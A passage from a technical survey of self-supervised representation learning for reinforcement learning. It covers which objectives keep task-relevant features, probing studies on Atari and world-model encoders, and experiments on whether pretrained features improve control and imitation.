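The last example fails the condition above it because of the "drop" action. An agent that still holds the key can drop it and block its own path, while "drop" does nothing for an agent without the key. The best action is the same in both states, but the value of "drop" differs.

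Three of these conditions depend directly on reward or value, and the fourth depends on reward through the optimal action. A self-supervised objective that does not use reward can therefore guarantee them only by keeping enough information for *every* reward function. Exact reconstruction does this when the agent observes the full state, and forward information does it under the assumptions of the proof. The state-only and inverse objectives can merge states that must stay distinct even at the lowest level.

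Latent prediction alone guarantees none of these levels, because its features can collapse to a constant vector. Ni and colleagues prove that adding latent prediction to an agent that learns exact optimal values is enough for bisimulation, but the reward then shapes the features through the values.

Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that no reward-free objective can be sufficient for every reward while keeping less information than forward information does, but they leave the question open.

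### Reconstruction and a small key

The guarantee for reconstruction applies only when the decoder reproduces the image exactly. For example, a key that occupies 4×4 pixels of an 84×84 image covers 16 of 7,056 pixels, or about 0.23%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a decoder that always leaves out the key adds at most 0.23% of the largest possible squared error.

Even a minor variation elsewhere can matter more to the loss. Suppose a white key on a black background is present in half the frames, always in the same place. Without information about the key, the decoder's best guess for its pixels is 0.5, and the squared error is

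$$16 \times 0.5^2 = 4.$$

Now let the brightness of the whole image vary slightly, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Ignoring this costs

$$7056 \times 0.05^2 \approx 17.6.$$

An encoder with room for one more feature lowers its loss more than four times as much by recording the brightness as by recording the key. The two reductions are equal when the standard deviation of the brightness is about 0.024. If the key can appear anywhere, leaving it out adds up to 16 to the loss for each frame in which it appears, but the encoder then needs several features to record where it is.

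A representation can have very low reconstruction error and still lose exactly the information the agent needs. Rakelly and colleagues similarly conjecture that a variational autoencoder with no reconstruction error would be sufficient, but that others might not be.

### When the door makes the key worth keeping

With forward prediction, an encoder that keeps the state of the door has to predict what "toggle" will do to the door. That prediction depends on whether the agent holds the key, not on how many pixels the key occupies.

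Suppose the features record whether the door is open (1) or not (0), but not whether the agent has the key. Let $q$ be the fraction of transitions in which the agent toggles a locked door, and suppose it has the key in half of these. The best prediction of the door's next state in these transitions is then 0.5, so leaving out the key adds $0.25q$ to the mean squared error.

If the agent never tries the locked door, $q$ is zero and information about the key does not help predict what happens at the door. The data must include attempts both with and without the key. An expert toggles the door only when it has the key, so in expert data "toggle" always opens the door and the key adds nothing to the prediction. The proof for forward information assumes that the data include every action in every state, which covers both kinds of attempt.

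A random policy can meet this requirement and still put very little pressure on the encoder to keep the information. If the agent faces the locked door in 1% of steps and chooses "toggle" one time in seven, $q$ is 1/700 and the penalty is about 0.0004. An encoder with limited space could reduce the loss more by keeping many other regularities in the data.

Forward information would favour encoding whether the agent has the key even if there were no door, because an agent that has the key now will probably still have it at the next step. An exact maximiser of $J_{\text{fwd}}$ must therefore keep this feature whenever the data include states with and without the key. The door matters most when the encoder cannot keep every predictable feature.

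### Features that nobody can predict

A traffic light may matter more than anything else in view, even though its next colour is unpredictable. In *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, Pendharkar (2026) tested such a case with 12×12 images. A 3×3 patch in one corner showed a bit that was redrawn at random each step, over a background that changed predictably. The agent earned a reward if its action matched the bit.

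Pendharkar trained the same encoder with different objectives and tested whether a linear probe could recover the bit. With latent prediction, the probe scored 0.51, where chance was 0.50. Adding the action to the predictor or using inverse dynamics gave 0.52. Increasing the latent features from 16 to 1,024 raised the score for latent prediction only from 0.510 to 0.558. When Pendharkar also trained the encoder to predict reward, the probe scored 1.00, and it still scored 0.77 when only 2% of the transitions had reward labels.

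The reward here depends on the action as well as the state, so this example does not contradict the proof that forward information is sufficient for every reward. Rakelly and colleagues note that the guarantee can fail when, as here, the bit determines which action is rewarded but has no effect on the next state. If a correct action switched on a lamp that the encoder tracked, the bit would help predict the lamp and so would be worth keeping.

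Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, turn this into a general account of latent prediction. They argue that training selects features as a set, and prove that an ideally trained encoder keeps the set $S$ that maximises

$$I\big(Y_t(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S)\big),$$

where $Y_t(S)$ is the joint value of the features in $S$ at time $t$. The choice is among sets that fit the capacity fixed by the training objective. An unpredictable feature can belong to the best set if it helps to predict the others. For instance, the colour of a traffic light helps to predict whether a waiting cyclist will move.

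To test this, Levy and colleagues trained encoders on collages with two images and a red or green light. At each step, the light changed at random and one of the images was replaced. With probability $q$, the light's current colour determined which one; otherwise the choice was random. As $q$ rose, probes decoded the light's colour from the features more accurately, even though its next colour remained unpredictable.

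Another experiment used two pairs of images that competed for space in the features. Strengthening the link between the images in one pair made the second pair harder to read from the features, even though the second pair itself had not changed. A feature can therefore disappear because something unrelated became easier to predict. Levy and colleagues deliberately used only three latent features, and they have not measured how large these effects are in large systems trained on natural data.

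In Pendharkar's experiment, reconstruction kept the relevant bit perfectly, along with every irrelevant feature. But the patch covered 6.25% of the image, about 28 times the share covered by the small key described above. The encoder also had 128 latent features for 144 pixels, so it hardly had to compress the image.

### Distractors and inverse models

An encoder that is free to keep anything predictable may fill up with distractors. One response is to keep only what the agent can control. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) introduced a formal model of this problem, the exogenous block Markov decision process. Each observation combines a controllable state, which changes with the agent's actions, and exogenous noise, which evolves independently of them. The noise may be correlated over time, like passing traffic, which can make it predictable.

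AC-State, the method in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022), tries to recover the controllable part. It extends inverse dynamics to observations several steps apart and predicts the *first* action taken between them:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log g\big(a_t \mid e(o_t), e(o_{t+k}), k\big)\right]$$

Among the encoders with the lowest loss, AC-State chooses the one with the fewest distinct outputs, which removes the noise. The original proof assumes a finite set of controllable states with deterministic transitions, where the agent can get from any of these states to any other in at most $D$ steps. It uses gaps $k$ up to $D$.

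Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, found an error in this proof. The loss forces an encoder to separate two states only if some earlier state leads to both in the same number of steps, and this number can exceed $D$. Their example has four states and $D = 3$, but one pair needs four steps. They prove that when such a number exists, it is at most $2D^2 + D$, which is 21 for $D = 3$ and 820 for $D = 20$.

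Sometimes there is no such number. For example, suppose an agent must move to an adjacent square of a chessboard at every step. The colour of its square alternates, so it can never reach both a black square and a white square in the same number of steps. Predicting past actions may then fail to separate a black square from a white one, however large $k$ is. Levine and colleagues solve this by adding a latent forward model. They prove that, with enough steps, every encoder that minimises the combined loss recovers a correct controllable state.

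Under these assumptions, an encoder keeps information about the key and the door, because the agent controls both. If the door cannot be locked again, one of the assumptions fails, because the agent cannot return to the states in which it was locked. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) notes that its robot-like setting, with continuous states and actions and only single-step inverse models, also falls outside the theory.

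A more basic limitation is that the method treats anything the agent cannot control as irrelevant. The falling fruit and the traffic light are exogenous in this sense, and so is a goal square that moves between episodes, if we ignore that reaching it ends the episode. Predicting over several steps therefore does not remove this weakness of inverse dynamics.

### Doorways in the state graph

The strongest positive result for reward-free features concerns the layout of the environment. Let $P$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy that collected the data. The *Laplacian* is $\Delta = I - P$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. An eigenvector $v$ of the Laplacian assigns a number to each state and satisfies

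$$\Delta v = \lambda v, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad Pv = (1-\lambda)v.$$

The expected value of $v$ after one step is therefore $1-\lambda$ times its current value. When $\lambda$ is small, $v$ changes slowly as the agent moves. Slowly changing features are easy to predict. *R2R2* (2026) reports that the best $k$ features for latent prediction span the top $k$ eigenvectors of $P$. Levy and colleagues note that such analyses assume linear encoders and predictors, and features that evolve independently.

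A small example shows how these eigenvectors can pick out a doorway. Take two rooms of three cells each. Within a room every cell borders the other two, and one cell also borders the doorway between the rooms. The agent moves to a random neighbouring cell at each step. The eigenvector with $\lambda = 0$ is constant and carries no information. The next two are:

| $\lambda$ | Far cells, left room | Near cell, left room | Doorway | Near cell, right room | Far cells, right room |
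|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.76 | 0 | −0.76 | −1 |
| 0.77 | 1 | −0.54 | −2.37 | −0.54 | 1 |

The first shows which room the agent is in, with the doorway at the boundary. The second has its most extreme value at the doorway, so a linear reward that gives it a negative weight is highest there. The doorway stands out only because every path between the rooms goes through it. No one labelled it or gave a reward for reaching it.

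The same reasoning can apply to events. In DoorKey, unlocking the door connects two large groups of states, those with the door locked and those with it unlocked, so an eigenvector can separate the groups. However, the data must include the unlocking, and something, such as a new episode, must return the agent to the locked states.

A bottleneck is a property of the environment's dynamics, so Alice's purple door may not be one. A wide opening between two rooms may not stand out in the eigenvectors. The eigenvectors also do not mark a goal square in the corner of a room as a goal.

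A slowly changing distractor can displace the doorway feature. Suppose a lamp in the example switches between on and off with probability 0.01 at each step, whatever the agent does. The lamp feature is then an eigenvector of the combined system with $1-\lambda = 0.98$. The corresponding values are 0.88 for the room feature, 0.86 for the product of the lamp and room features, and only 0.23 for the doorway feature. Latent prediction with three features besides the constant one would therefore keep the lamp, the room and their product, and lose the doorway feature.

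### A fixed number of features for every reward

Even without distractors, a short list of features cannot represent every reward. Suppose there are $N$ equally common states and $d$ linearly independent features, and the reward is non-zero in only one randomly chosen state. The best approximation of the reward by a weighted sum of the features keeps, on average, a fraction $d/N$ of the reward's squared size. With 1,000 states and 50 features, that is 5%, regardless of which features are chosen.

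Some features still lead to better behaviour than others. In *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, Ollivier (2025) derived the best $d$ features without assuming that the later rewards are weighted sums of those features. The same features were best for three families of rewards: random values in every state, a single random goal, and rewards of random size scattered over a few states.

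In Ollivier's analysis, what matters is the *advantage*, the amount by which one action is better or worse than the average action in the same state. The best features are the rewards that create the largest advantages for their size. Each has an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ that measures this effect, and the expected gain from the best $d$ features is proportional to

$$\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_d$$

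for random values everywhere or a single random goal. These $\lambda_i$ are not the eigenvalues of the Laplacian. A fixed $d$ misses the gain from all the later terms.

Ollivier also shows why the *Bellman gap*, a natural measure of error, cannot be used to choose the features. The gap measures how far estimated action values are from being consistent with the reward and the next step's values. For the same two families, its average squared size depends only on the number of linearly independent features. Rakelly and colleagues saw a similar problem in the catcher game, where sufficient and insufficient features gave roughly the same error in the estimated values but very different policies.

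The best features also depend on the discount factor. In a deterministic environment with $\gamma$ near 1, they capture broad variations in reward across the environment, much like the slow eigenvectors above. They generally differ from the usual Laplacian features, although the two can coincide when the random walk is reversible. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, the best features capture sharp differences between the rewards for different actions in the same state. Features chosen for long-term goals can therefore be poor for predicting immediate rewards.

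These results hold approximately for policies close to the one that collected the data. This restriction matters in DoorKey, because a policy close to a random one will seldom unlock the door. Ollivier does not provide an algorithm for learning the features.

A list of features can express every goal exactly only if it has as many features as there are states, as in the one-feature-per-state version in *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021). Shorter lists of smooth features tend to blur a reward on a single square into the squares around it. Even in the two-room example, a reward of exactly 1 at the doorway and 0 elsewhere needs the eigenvector with the *largest* $\lambda$, which a method favouring slow features would drop first.

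## What probes find in self-supervised encoders

The proofs establish what information an encoder can lose under a given objective, and researchers use probes to find out what a particular trained encoder has lost. Probes need the true value of each property in thousands of frames. A gridworld's code supplies these values directly, but an old video game outputs only a picture and a score.

### Labels from Atari memory

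Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, took the missing labels from the emulator's memory. An Atari 2600 game keeps its state in 128 bytes, with the player's horizontal position in one byte, for example, and the number of lives in another. Using annotated source code, they identified the important bytes in 22 games, which gave them about 300 labels.

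*Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* tests four self-supervised methods: a VAE, a model that predicts the pixels of the next frame, contrastive predictive coding (CPC), and ST-DIM, a contrastive method the paper introduces. Each encoder had 256 features and was trained on frames from an agent that acted at random. The encoders were then frozen, and a linear probe for each label was fitted on 35,000 frames.

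The table includes three reference points. "Majority" always guesses the most common value, "untrained" is the same network with random weights, and "supervised" trains the encoder and the probe together on the labels. Scores are F1, which combines precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 1.

| Category | Labels | Majority | Untrained | VAE | Next frame | CPC | ST-DIM | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
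| Position of small objects, such as the ball in Pong | 27 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Position of the agent | 39 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Position of other objects, such as ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man | 124 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives and display | 49 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Miscellaneous, such as the room number | 70 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
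| Mean over games | | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

Every encoder, including the supervised one, scores lowest on small objects, so the difficulty is not entirely due to the self-supervised objective. The VAE does no better on them than an untrained network, as expected, since missing a few pixels barely changes the reconstruction error.

ST-DIM reduces this problem by working on patches. It learns by matching features of a frame to patches of the next frame. Each patch covers about a sixteenth of the image, so a small object fills much more of a patch than of a whole frame. When Anand and colleagues removed the patches and matched only whole frames, the score for small objects fell from 0.51 to 0.37.

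The untrained network does surprisingly well. Averaged over games, it beats the majority guess by 0.30, compared with 0.54 for ST-DIM. Random convolutional layers scramble an image but discard relatively little of it, so a probe can often still find a large object. For small objects, the untrained network beats the majority guess by only 0.05, compared with 0.37 for ST-DIM. Training therefore helps most with small objects, provided that the objective suits them.

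An easy feature can also keep an encoder from learning others. The screen in Boxing shows a clock, and a contrastive encoder can match frames by the time without learning where the boxers are. CPC did this, scoring 0.79 on the clock but 0.19 and 0.04 on the player's horizontal and vertical positions. Next-frame prediction scored higher on the player's position (0.54 and 0.43) than on the clock (0.27), because the boxers cover many more pixels. ST-DIM scored 0.92 on the clock, and 0.56 and 0.37 on the position.

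### The key in Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is the Atari game closest to DoorKey, because the player has to collect keys to open doors. The University of Stuttgart's programming notebook *Get RAM state of Montezuma's Revenge* lists the benchmark's 15 labels for the game. Two give the position of a "key_monster", one counts the items in the player's inventory, and one is called "room_state", but none is named for a door.

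ST-DIM scored 0.78 on this game, next-frame prediction 0.74, the untrained network 0.68 and the VAE 0.38. Each score is an average over the key's labels and others, such as the player's position and the game score, and Anand and colleagues give no separate figure for the key.

The key may hardly have counted in the benchmark, which drops any variable with an entropy below 0.6 because a value that almost never changes is trivial to predict. If the entropy is in bits, a yes-or-no variable passes only when its rarer value occurs in at least 15% of frames. A random agent seldom reaches the key. Anand and colleagues also collected data with an agent they had trained for 50 million steps. Picking up a key earns points, but that agent's average score in this game was 0. The inventory count would then have been nearly constant, and the filter would have removed it. The rule is sensible for a benchmark,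 but it excludes the rare events that a task like DoorKey depends on.

A NeurIPS reviewer of *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) objected that the labels for one game covered only the first room, and listed the number of keys among the most important state variables. Anand and colleagues then extended the labels in some games. The reviewer also pointed out that decoding a variable does not show whether it is important.

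### Flappy Bird and Sonic

The same objective can succeed in one game and fail in another. In *Supervise Thyself*, Racah and Pal (2019) trained encoders with 32 features on 10,000 random-play frames from each of two games. In Flappy Bird, a small bird flaps up and down between large pipes that scroll past. Sonic the Hedgehog has more complicated graphics and physics.

Two of the objectives concern time. Temporal distance classification predicts how many steps separate two frames, and tuple verification predicts whether three frames are in the right order. The probe had to place each object in one of 16 position ranges, so a uniform random guess would be right 6.25% of the time. The last three columns give the accuracy of the same probes, without retraining, after the colours change in Flappy Bird or the level changes in Sonic.

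| Encoder | Bird | Pipe | Sonic | Bird, new colours | Pipe, new colours | Sonic, new level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.6% | 52.1% | 23.9% | 34.0% | 7.4% | 28.3% |
| VAE | 36.2% | 76.5% | 53.8% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 34.6% |
| Inverse dynamics | 91.7% | 81.6% | 25.8% | 36.5% | 8.9% | 27.3% |
| Tuple verification | 75.4% | 87.1% | 11.2% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 14.4% |
| Temporal distance | 56.1% | 92.4% | 10.4% | 46.9% | 16.2% | 13.6% |

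The VAE again encoded the large object and missed the small one. Inverse dynamics best encoded the bird, which the player controls. It also encoded the pipe, although its objective does little to favor encoding objects that no action moves.

In Sonic, inverse dynamics did barely better than the untrained network. Racah and Pal suggest that actions and images are too loosely linked in this game. For example, pressing "right" does nothing while Sonic is in the air, and the view moves when he jumps. Both time-based objectives did worse than the untrained network, perhaps because the scrolling background has no consistent landmark like the pipes.

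Changing the colours reduced the probes' accuracy even more. Some did worse than a uniform guess, so the features that had indicated the bird's position now indicated the wrong place. A high probe score on familiar frames doesn't show that the encoder's representation of the bird will still work when the appearance changes. But this small study covered only two games, and the ranking of the methods may not hold elsewhere.

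### Keypoints that should follow objects

A *spatial autoencoder* has a bottleneck meant to encode positions. It compresses an image into a list of points on the image plane, called keypoints, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. Nothing guarantees that a keypoint will follow an object. In *Tracking Object Positions in Reinforcement Learning*, Cramer, Reiher and Trimpe (2024) developed a way to measure whether it does.

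A keypoint might follow the corner of a cube while the label gives its centre. The metric therefore first fits a matrix $A$ and an offset $b$ that map the keypoint $z_t$ as closely as possible to the object's true position $x_t$. It then adds up the remaining error over an episode:

$$e = \sum_t \lVert A z_t + b - x_t \rVert^2$$

The object counts as tracked if its best keypoint has an error below a set threshold. This test works like a very small probe, with six fitted numbers and access to one keypoint at a time. Like other probes, it needs a baseline, because if an object never moved, setting $A$ to zero and $b$ to the object's position would give zero error regardless of the keypoints.

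Cramer and colleagues trained each architecture 24 times on a simulated task in which a robot arm pushes a cube to a target. The cube was the easiest to track. The target was harder, which they attribute to its smaller size and rare movement. With one basic architecture, every run learned to track the cube but only a few learned to track the target. The tip of the arm was harder still for most architectures, although the arm covers far more pixels than the cube or the target. The autoencoders reconstructed the arm early but only vaguely, and few runs had a keypoint that stayed on one part of it.

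KeyNet, the best of the standard architectures, tracked 68% of the objects on average and the tip of the arm in only 17% of runs. Cramer and colleagues then penalised sudden changes in a keypoint's velocity, made the size of each keypoint's area of influence learnable, and gave the decoder a fixed background image so that the keypoints could mainly represent moving objects. The modified KeyNet tracked 99% of the objects, including the tip in 96% of runs. Reconstruction can therefore preserve a small, rarely moving object with a suitable architecture. All three changes were general, but the researchers needed the true positions of the relevant objects to tell that the changes worked.

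Agents trained on the keypoints succeeded more often when the autoencoder tracked more objects, but which objects it tracked also mattered. Two architectures tracked about the same number, but one was better at tracking the target and the other at tracking the tip of the arm. Agents did better with the one that tracked the tip well. When they also received the tip's position from the robot's own sensors, they did better with the one that tracked the target well, so the value of a feature depended on what other information the agent had.

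### Probing for reward and expert actions

The probes so far require someone to choose which variables to test. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2022) replaces this choice with two targets that exist in most tasks. One probe predicts whether a frame brings a reward, and the other predicts the action an expert would take.

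They trained encoders on 1.5 million frames from nine Atari games, recorded by a partly trained agent. The action probe used a fully trained agent as the expert. To check whether the probe scores matched performance in reinforcement learning, they also trained new agents on the frozen features for 100,000 steps per game and scored them on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance.

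Reward probe scores predicted agent performance well. The encoder with the lowest reward F1 (52.7 out of 100) produced the weakest agents, with a human-normalized score of 0.24, and the one with the highest (70.3) produced the best, at 0.96. The rank correlation between reward F1 and agent performance was significant at $p < 0.001$. The correlation for the action probe was weaker, at 0.57 or 0.39 depending on how Zhang and colleagues averaged the game scores. These correlations may not hold for very different encoders, because the results table has only nine, all from the same family of latent-prediction methods. A reward probe took ten minutes, compared with 8 to 12 hours to train one agent.

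The probes also showed a partial collapse in latent prediction when its target was a slow-moving copy of the encoder. On reward, this method scored only 25.9 by itself and 57.3 with inverse dynamics added. The best encoder instead predicted the features of a frozen, untrained network. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a target preserves fine detail that a learned target may lose. Because the target is frozen, the encoder also cannot make it easier to predict.

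A reward probe tests whether the features fit one particular task, because the reward depends on what the task's designer cares about. If researchers use the probe's score to choose among encoders, reward has influenced which features they use, even though no encoder saw a reward during training. The chosen encoder could still be poor for another reward in the same environment.

In DoorKey, both probes can fail to detect that an encoder ignores the key. A reward probe tests only whether the features reveal that the agent is on the goal square, so an encoder that ignores the key and the door could pass. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs rewards that are not too sparse. An action probe comes closer to testing what the agent needs to act, but an encoder that ignores the key could pass this probe too, because an expert facing the locked door always has the key and chooses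 "toggle".

An observer trying to infer someone's goal can't use the reward probe to choose $\phi$, because the observer doesn't know the reward. An observer with a record of the person's actions could use an action probe instead, but one who sees only a single state, as in Deep RLSP, can't use either probe.

### Encoders of 2026

Many recent probing studies concern *world models*, networks that predict how a scene will change so that an agent can plan. Several of these models use latent prediction, and their encoders represent large or frequently moving things well. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) used rendered scenes of a robot arm to test encoders trained on internet video. A linear probe on V-JEPA 2, a latent-prediction encoder, located the object with an error of 9.8 mm, compared with 84.1 mm for a probe on raw pixels and 189.0 mm for always guessing the average position.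 The object was much harder to locate than the robot's hand from raw pixels, where the hand's error was 33.6 mm, but slightly easier from V-JEPA 2's features, where the hand's error was 11.4 mm.

*LeWorldModel* (2026) presents a latent-prediction model that learns from pixels and tests it in environments including TwoRoom, where a wall with a door divides the space. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reproduced the TwoRoom experiment, and a linear probe recovered the agent's position with a correlation of about 0.997. However, the agent's position changes constantly, and this correlation does not measure whether the encoder also represents the door.

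The same training method can produce features that leave out an object the task depends on. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) uses a task in which the agent must move one ball to a target without hitting another. If the features represent a ball, frames that show it in very different places should have very different features. The correlation between distance in position and distance in features was 0.40 for the ball to be avoided but −0.0008 for the ball the agent controls, even though the features as a whole had not collapsed.

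This test did not use a trained probe, which might have given a different answer. Suppose one ball's position changes the features by up to 10 units and the other's by up to 0.1. The distance between feature vectors then reflects almost only the first ball, but a linear probe can multiply the small signal by 100 and recover both positions. A planner that measures its progress by distance in the latent space would still mostly miss the second ball.

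These results don't settle whether small, rarely moving objects are still the weak point, because the objects in them are mostly large or move often. The closest recent evidence is Pendharkar's experiment, in which latent prediction left a small patch almost unreadable, but that patch changed unpredictably at every step. It appears to be an open question how well current encoders represent an object such as a key, which lies still until someone picks it up.

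### What a probe score can mean

A probe can recover a variable from an encoder's features even when the rest of the system ignores that variable or uses it badly. In TwoRoom, *LeWorldModel* matched or beat another model, PLDM, on every probe of the agent's position, yet it planned less well. The paper attributes the planning gap to the dynamics model, the planning procedure or some other factor outside the representation.

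A variable that a probe cannot read may still be present in a form the probe cannot use. Suppose two features are each 0 or 1, and the agent holds the key exactly when they differ. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, but a small neural network can classify all four. Angles cause a similar problem, since 359° and 1° look almost the same but are far apart as numbers. *Sub-JEPA* (2026), which modifies LeWorldModel, reports equal or better results for most properties, but its linear probe was slightly worse at reading the angle of a block. Such a result may reflect how the features encode rotation rather than how much information about it they retain.

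A more powerful probe avoids some of these failures, but it can compute the variable itself. The supervised network in the Atari study is in effect a very large probe on raw pixels, and it scored 0.82, higher than any self-supervised encoder. A probe of that size would reveal little about an encoder's features.

Applying the same probe to an untrained encoder helps separate what training contributed from what the probe and the architecture can do without it. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) used this control on photographs, along with a random linear map of the raw pixels. Both controls scored well below every trained encoder. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network added only 0.01 to 0.03 to each encoder's score.

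This control shows where the information came from but not whether it is useful, since a weighted sum of features can express a goal just as well if the relevant feature was already in the random weights.

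## Whether learned features improve control

An agent may not benefit from a property even if a probe can read it from the encoder's features. A more direct test is to train agents with and without self-supervised learning and compare their rewards. The result depends partly on how researchers combine the encoder with the agent. In *joint training*, the encoder learns from the self-supervised loss and the task's loss together. In *pretraining*, it learns from the self-supervised loss first, and the task's loss may then adjust it. Whenever the task's loss trains the encoder, it can add information that the self-supervised loss would have dropped. Freezing the encoder after pretraining is therefore a harder test of the self-supervised features, because the task's loss can't add what they lack.

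### Self-supervised losses and image augmentation

Image augmentation trains an agent on randomly cropped or shifted copies of each frame, so it learns that small shifts in the picture don't change the best action. Many self-supervised methods also use augmentation, so researchers who don't compare against an augmented baseline can mistake a gain from augmentation for a gain from the self-supervised loss.

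In *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2022) compared 19 added losses with such a baseline, SAC with random crops. They added each loss to this baseline and trained the agent jointly on both objectives. They used six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies such as the cheetah, with ten random seeds and 100,000 environment steps per run. Eleven of the losses did not improve on the baseline, and a few made the agent worse than one trained without any augmentation.

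The other eight losses did help, but a better choice of augmentation helped more. RAD, which differs from the baseline only in its augmentation, scored 388 on the running cheetah, compared with 172 for the baseline. DrQ, which averages its value estimates over two shifted copies of a frame, scored 360. Neither uses a self-supervised loss, and none of the 19 losses beat either of them over the six tasks. However, the added losses were used with the baseline's crops, so their comparison with RAD and DrQ also reflects a difference in augmentation, and only their comparison with the baseline isolates the effect of the loss.

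Seven of the 19 losses take the task's reward as an input or predict it, so they are not strictly self-supervised. One of them predicts the next features and the reward together. The features have 50 entries and the reward has one, so the reward at first made up about 2% of the error, just as a small key contributes little to the error on a large image. When Li and colleagues gave the two parts equal weight, the score rose from 12 to 216 on the cheetah and from 636 to 882 on a reaching task, where DrQ scored 714.

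Li and colleagues also searched automatically for the best weighted combination of losses. The best result came from a search over all six tasks at once and scored slightly above RAD and below DrQ. In all four of their searches, three on the Control Suite and one on an Atari game, the largest weight went to a loss for predicting reward. This suggests that the agents gained most from a signal about the task, although weights on losses with different scales are not strictly comparable.

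The ranking changed in other environments. On seven Atari games, augmentation reduced performance overall, and reconstruction was the only added loss that clearly improved on the plain agent. In a task where a real robot arm had to reach for an object, the agent learned no effective policy without augmentation. Simple random crops worked best there, ahead of DrQ, a contrastive loss and the combination found by one of the searches.

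### Imitation

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. Most of their experiments use *behavioural cloning*, which trains a network to predict the expert's action from each frame. They tested five objectives on ten tasks from the Control Suite; Procgen, a set of games whose layout and appearance vary between episodes; and MAGICAL, which tests whether an agent can still imitate the expert when a task's appearance and dynamics change.

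The table shows average scores for behavioural cloning on seven tasks. The pretrained encoders kept learning during imitation. "Next frame" predicts the pixels of the next frame from the current frame and the action.

| Task | No augmentation | Augmentation | VAE | SimCLR | Temporal CPC | Next frame | Inverse dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 617 | 690 | 458 | 687 | 661 | 482 | 669 |
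| Reacher | 452 | 874 | 880 | 907 | 893 | 774 | 890 |
| Finger spin | 940 | 730 | 751 | 726 | 723 | 718 | 748 |
| Fruitbot, new levels | 2.2 | 13.7 | 13.2 | 13.4 | 14.7 | −3 | 15.6 |
| Miner, new levels | 0.8 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| MatchRegions | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| MoveToRegion | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

On most of these tasks, augmentation made a large difference and pretraining then added little. The apparent exception is MoveToRegion, where all five objectives beat the augmented baseline. Imitation with neither augmentation nor pretraining scored 0.81 on that task, so pretraining may only have reversed a drop in performance caused by augmentation.

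Choosing an augmentation means assuming which features of the image matter for the task. In the finger-spin task, the best action depends on the angle of the finger, and Chen and colleagues believe that rotating the image confuses this signal. Shifting the image doesn't help either, because the relevant objects always stay in the same place. Augmentation reduced the score from 940 to 730, and no pretraining objective came close to restoring it.

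Joint training gave more extreme results. All five objectives improved the cheetah's score, from 690 to between 716 and 724. In MAGICAL's MoveToCorner task, however, temporal CPC reduced the score from 0.80 to 0.02, although pretraining with the same objective did no harm.

Chen and colleagues looked for the cause in CoinRun, a Procgen platform game. An encoder trained with SimCLR responded mainly to the background and less to obstacles and gold. The background's outline shifts quickly as the agent moves, which helps to tell frames apart. In finger spin, where the background hardly changes, an encoder trained with the same objective responded to the moving objects.

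How much attending to the background hurt performance depended on the imitation method used after pretraining. With behavioural cloning, SimCLR pretraining scored 6.8 on new CoinRun levels, compared with 6.7 without pretraining, perhaps because the expert's actions taught the encoder about the obstacles during imitation. With GAIL, it scored 2.1, compared with 3.4 without pretraining, although its scores varied widely between runs. Next-frame prediction and inverse dynamics raised the GAIL score to about 6. Both objectives require the encoder to capture the effects of actions, which may explain why they helped in CoinRun, but they did not help as much on most other tasks.

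Features that are poor for choosing actions may still be useful for predicting reward. In MAGICAL, a turn of a few degrees can change the correct action from "left" to "right" while barely changing the image. Reward tends to depend on something more visible, such as whether the agent overlaps a coloured region. In CoinRun, a VAE's features grouped frames more clearly by expected return than by the expert's action. Chen and colleagues suggest that methods which learn a reward or value might therefore benefit more from pretraining. They treat this as a conjecture, partly because GAIL, which contains a network that resembles a reward function, gained little from pretraining overall.

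### Changing only the features

Touati and colleagues designed an experiment in which the reward could not repair the encoder. They kept the successor-feature method fixed and changed only the feature function $\phi$. For each $\phi$, the experiment had four steps:

1. Train $\phi$ on a fixed dataset without rewards.
2. Learn the successor features of a family of policies, one for each weight vector $z$.
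3. Reveal a task through 10,000 states labelled with their rewards, and fit the weights $z$ that best express the reward as $z^\top\phi(s)$. In the maze, use the known goal state directly.
4. Run the policy for that $z$ without further training.

This procedure is called *zero-shot* reinforcement learning because the agent performs a new task without practising it. Touati and colleagues tested ten kinds of features on 13 tasks with a maze, a walker, a cheetah and a four-legged robot. They repeated the tests on datasets from three exploration methods, with ten seeds each. Because the datasets were fixed, no method could win by exploring better. Scores are percentages of the return achieved by offline TD3, a standard algorithm that learns each task from the same data with its rewards included.

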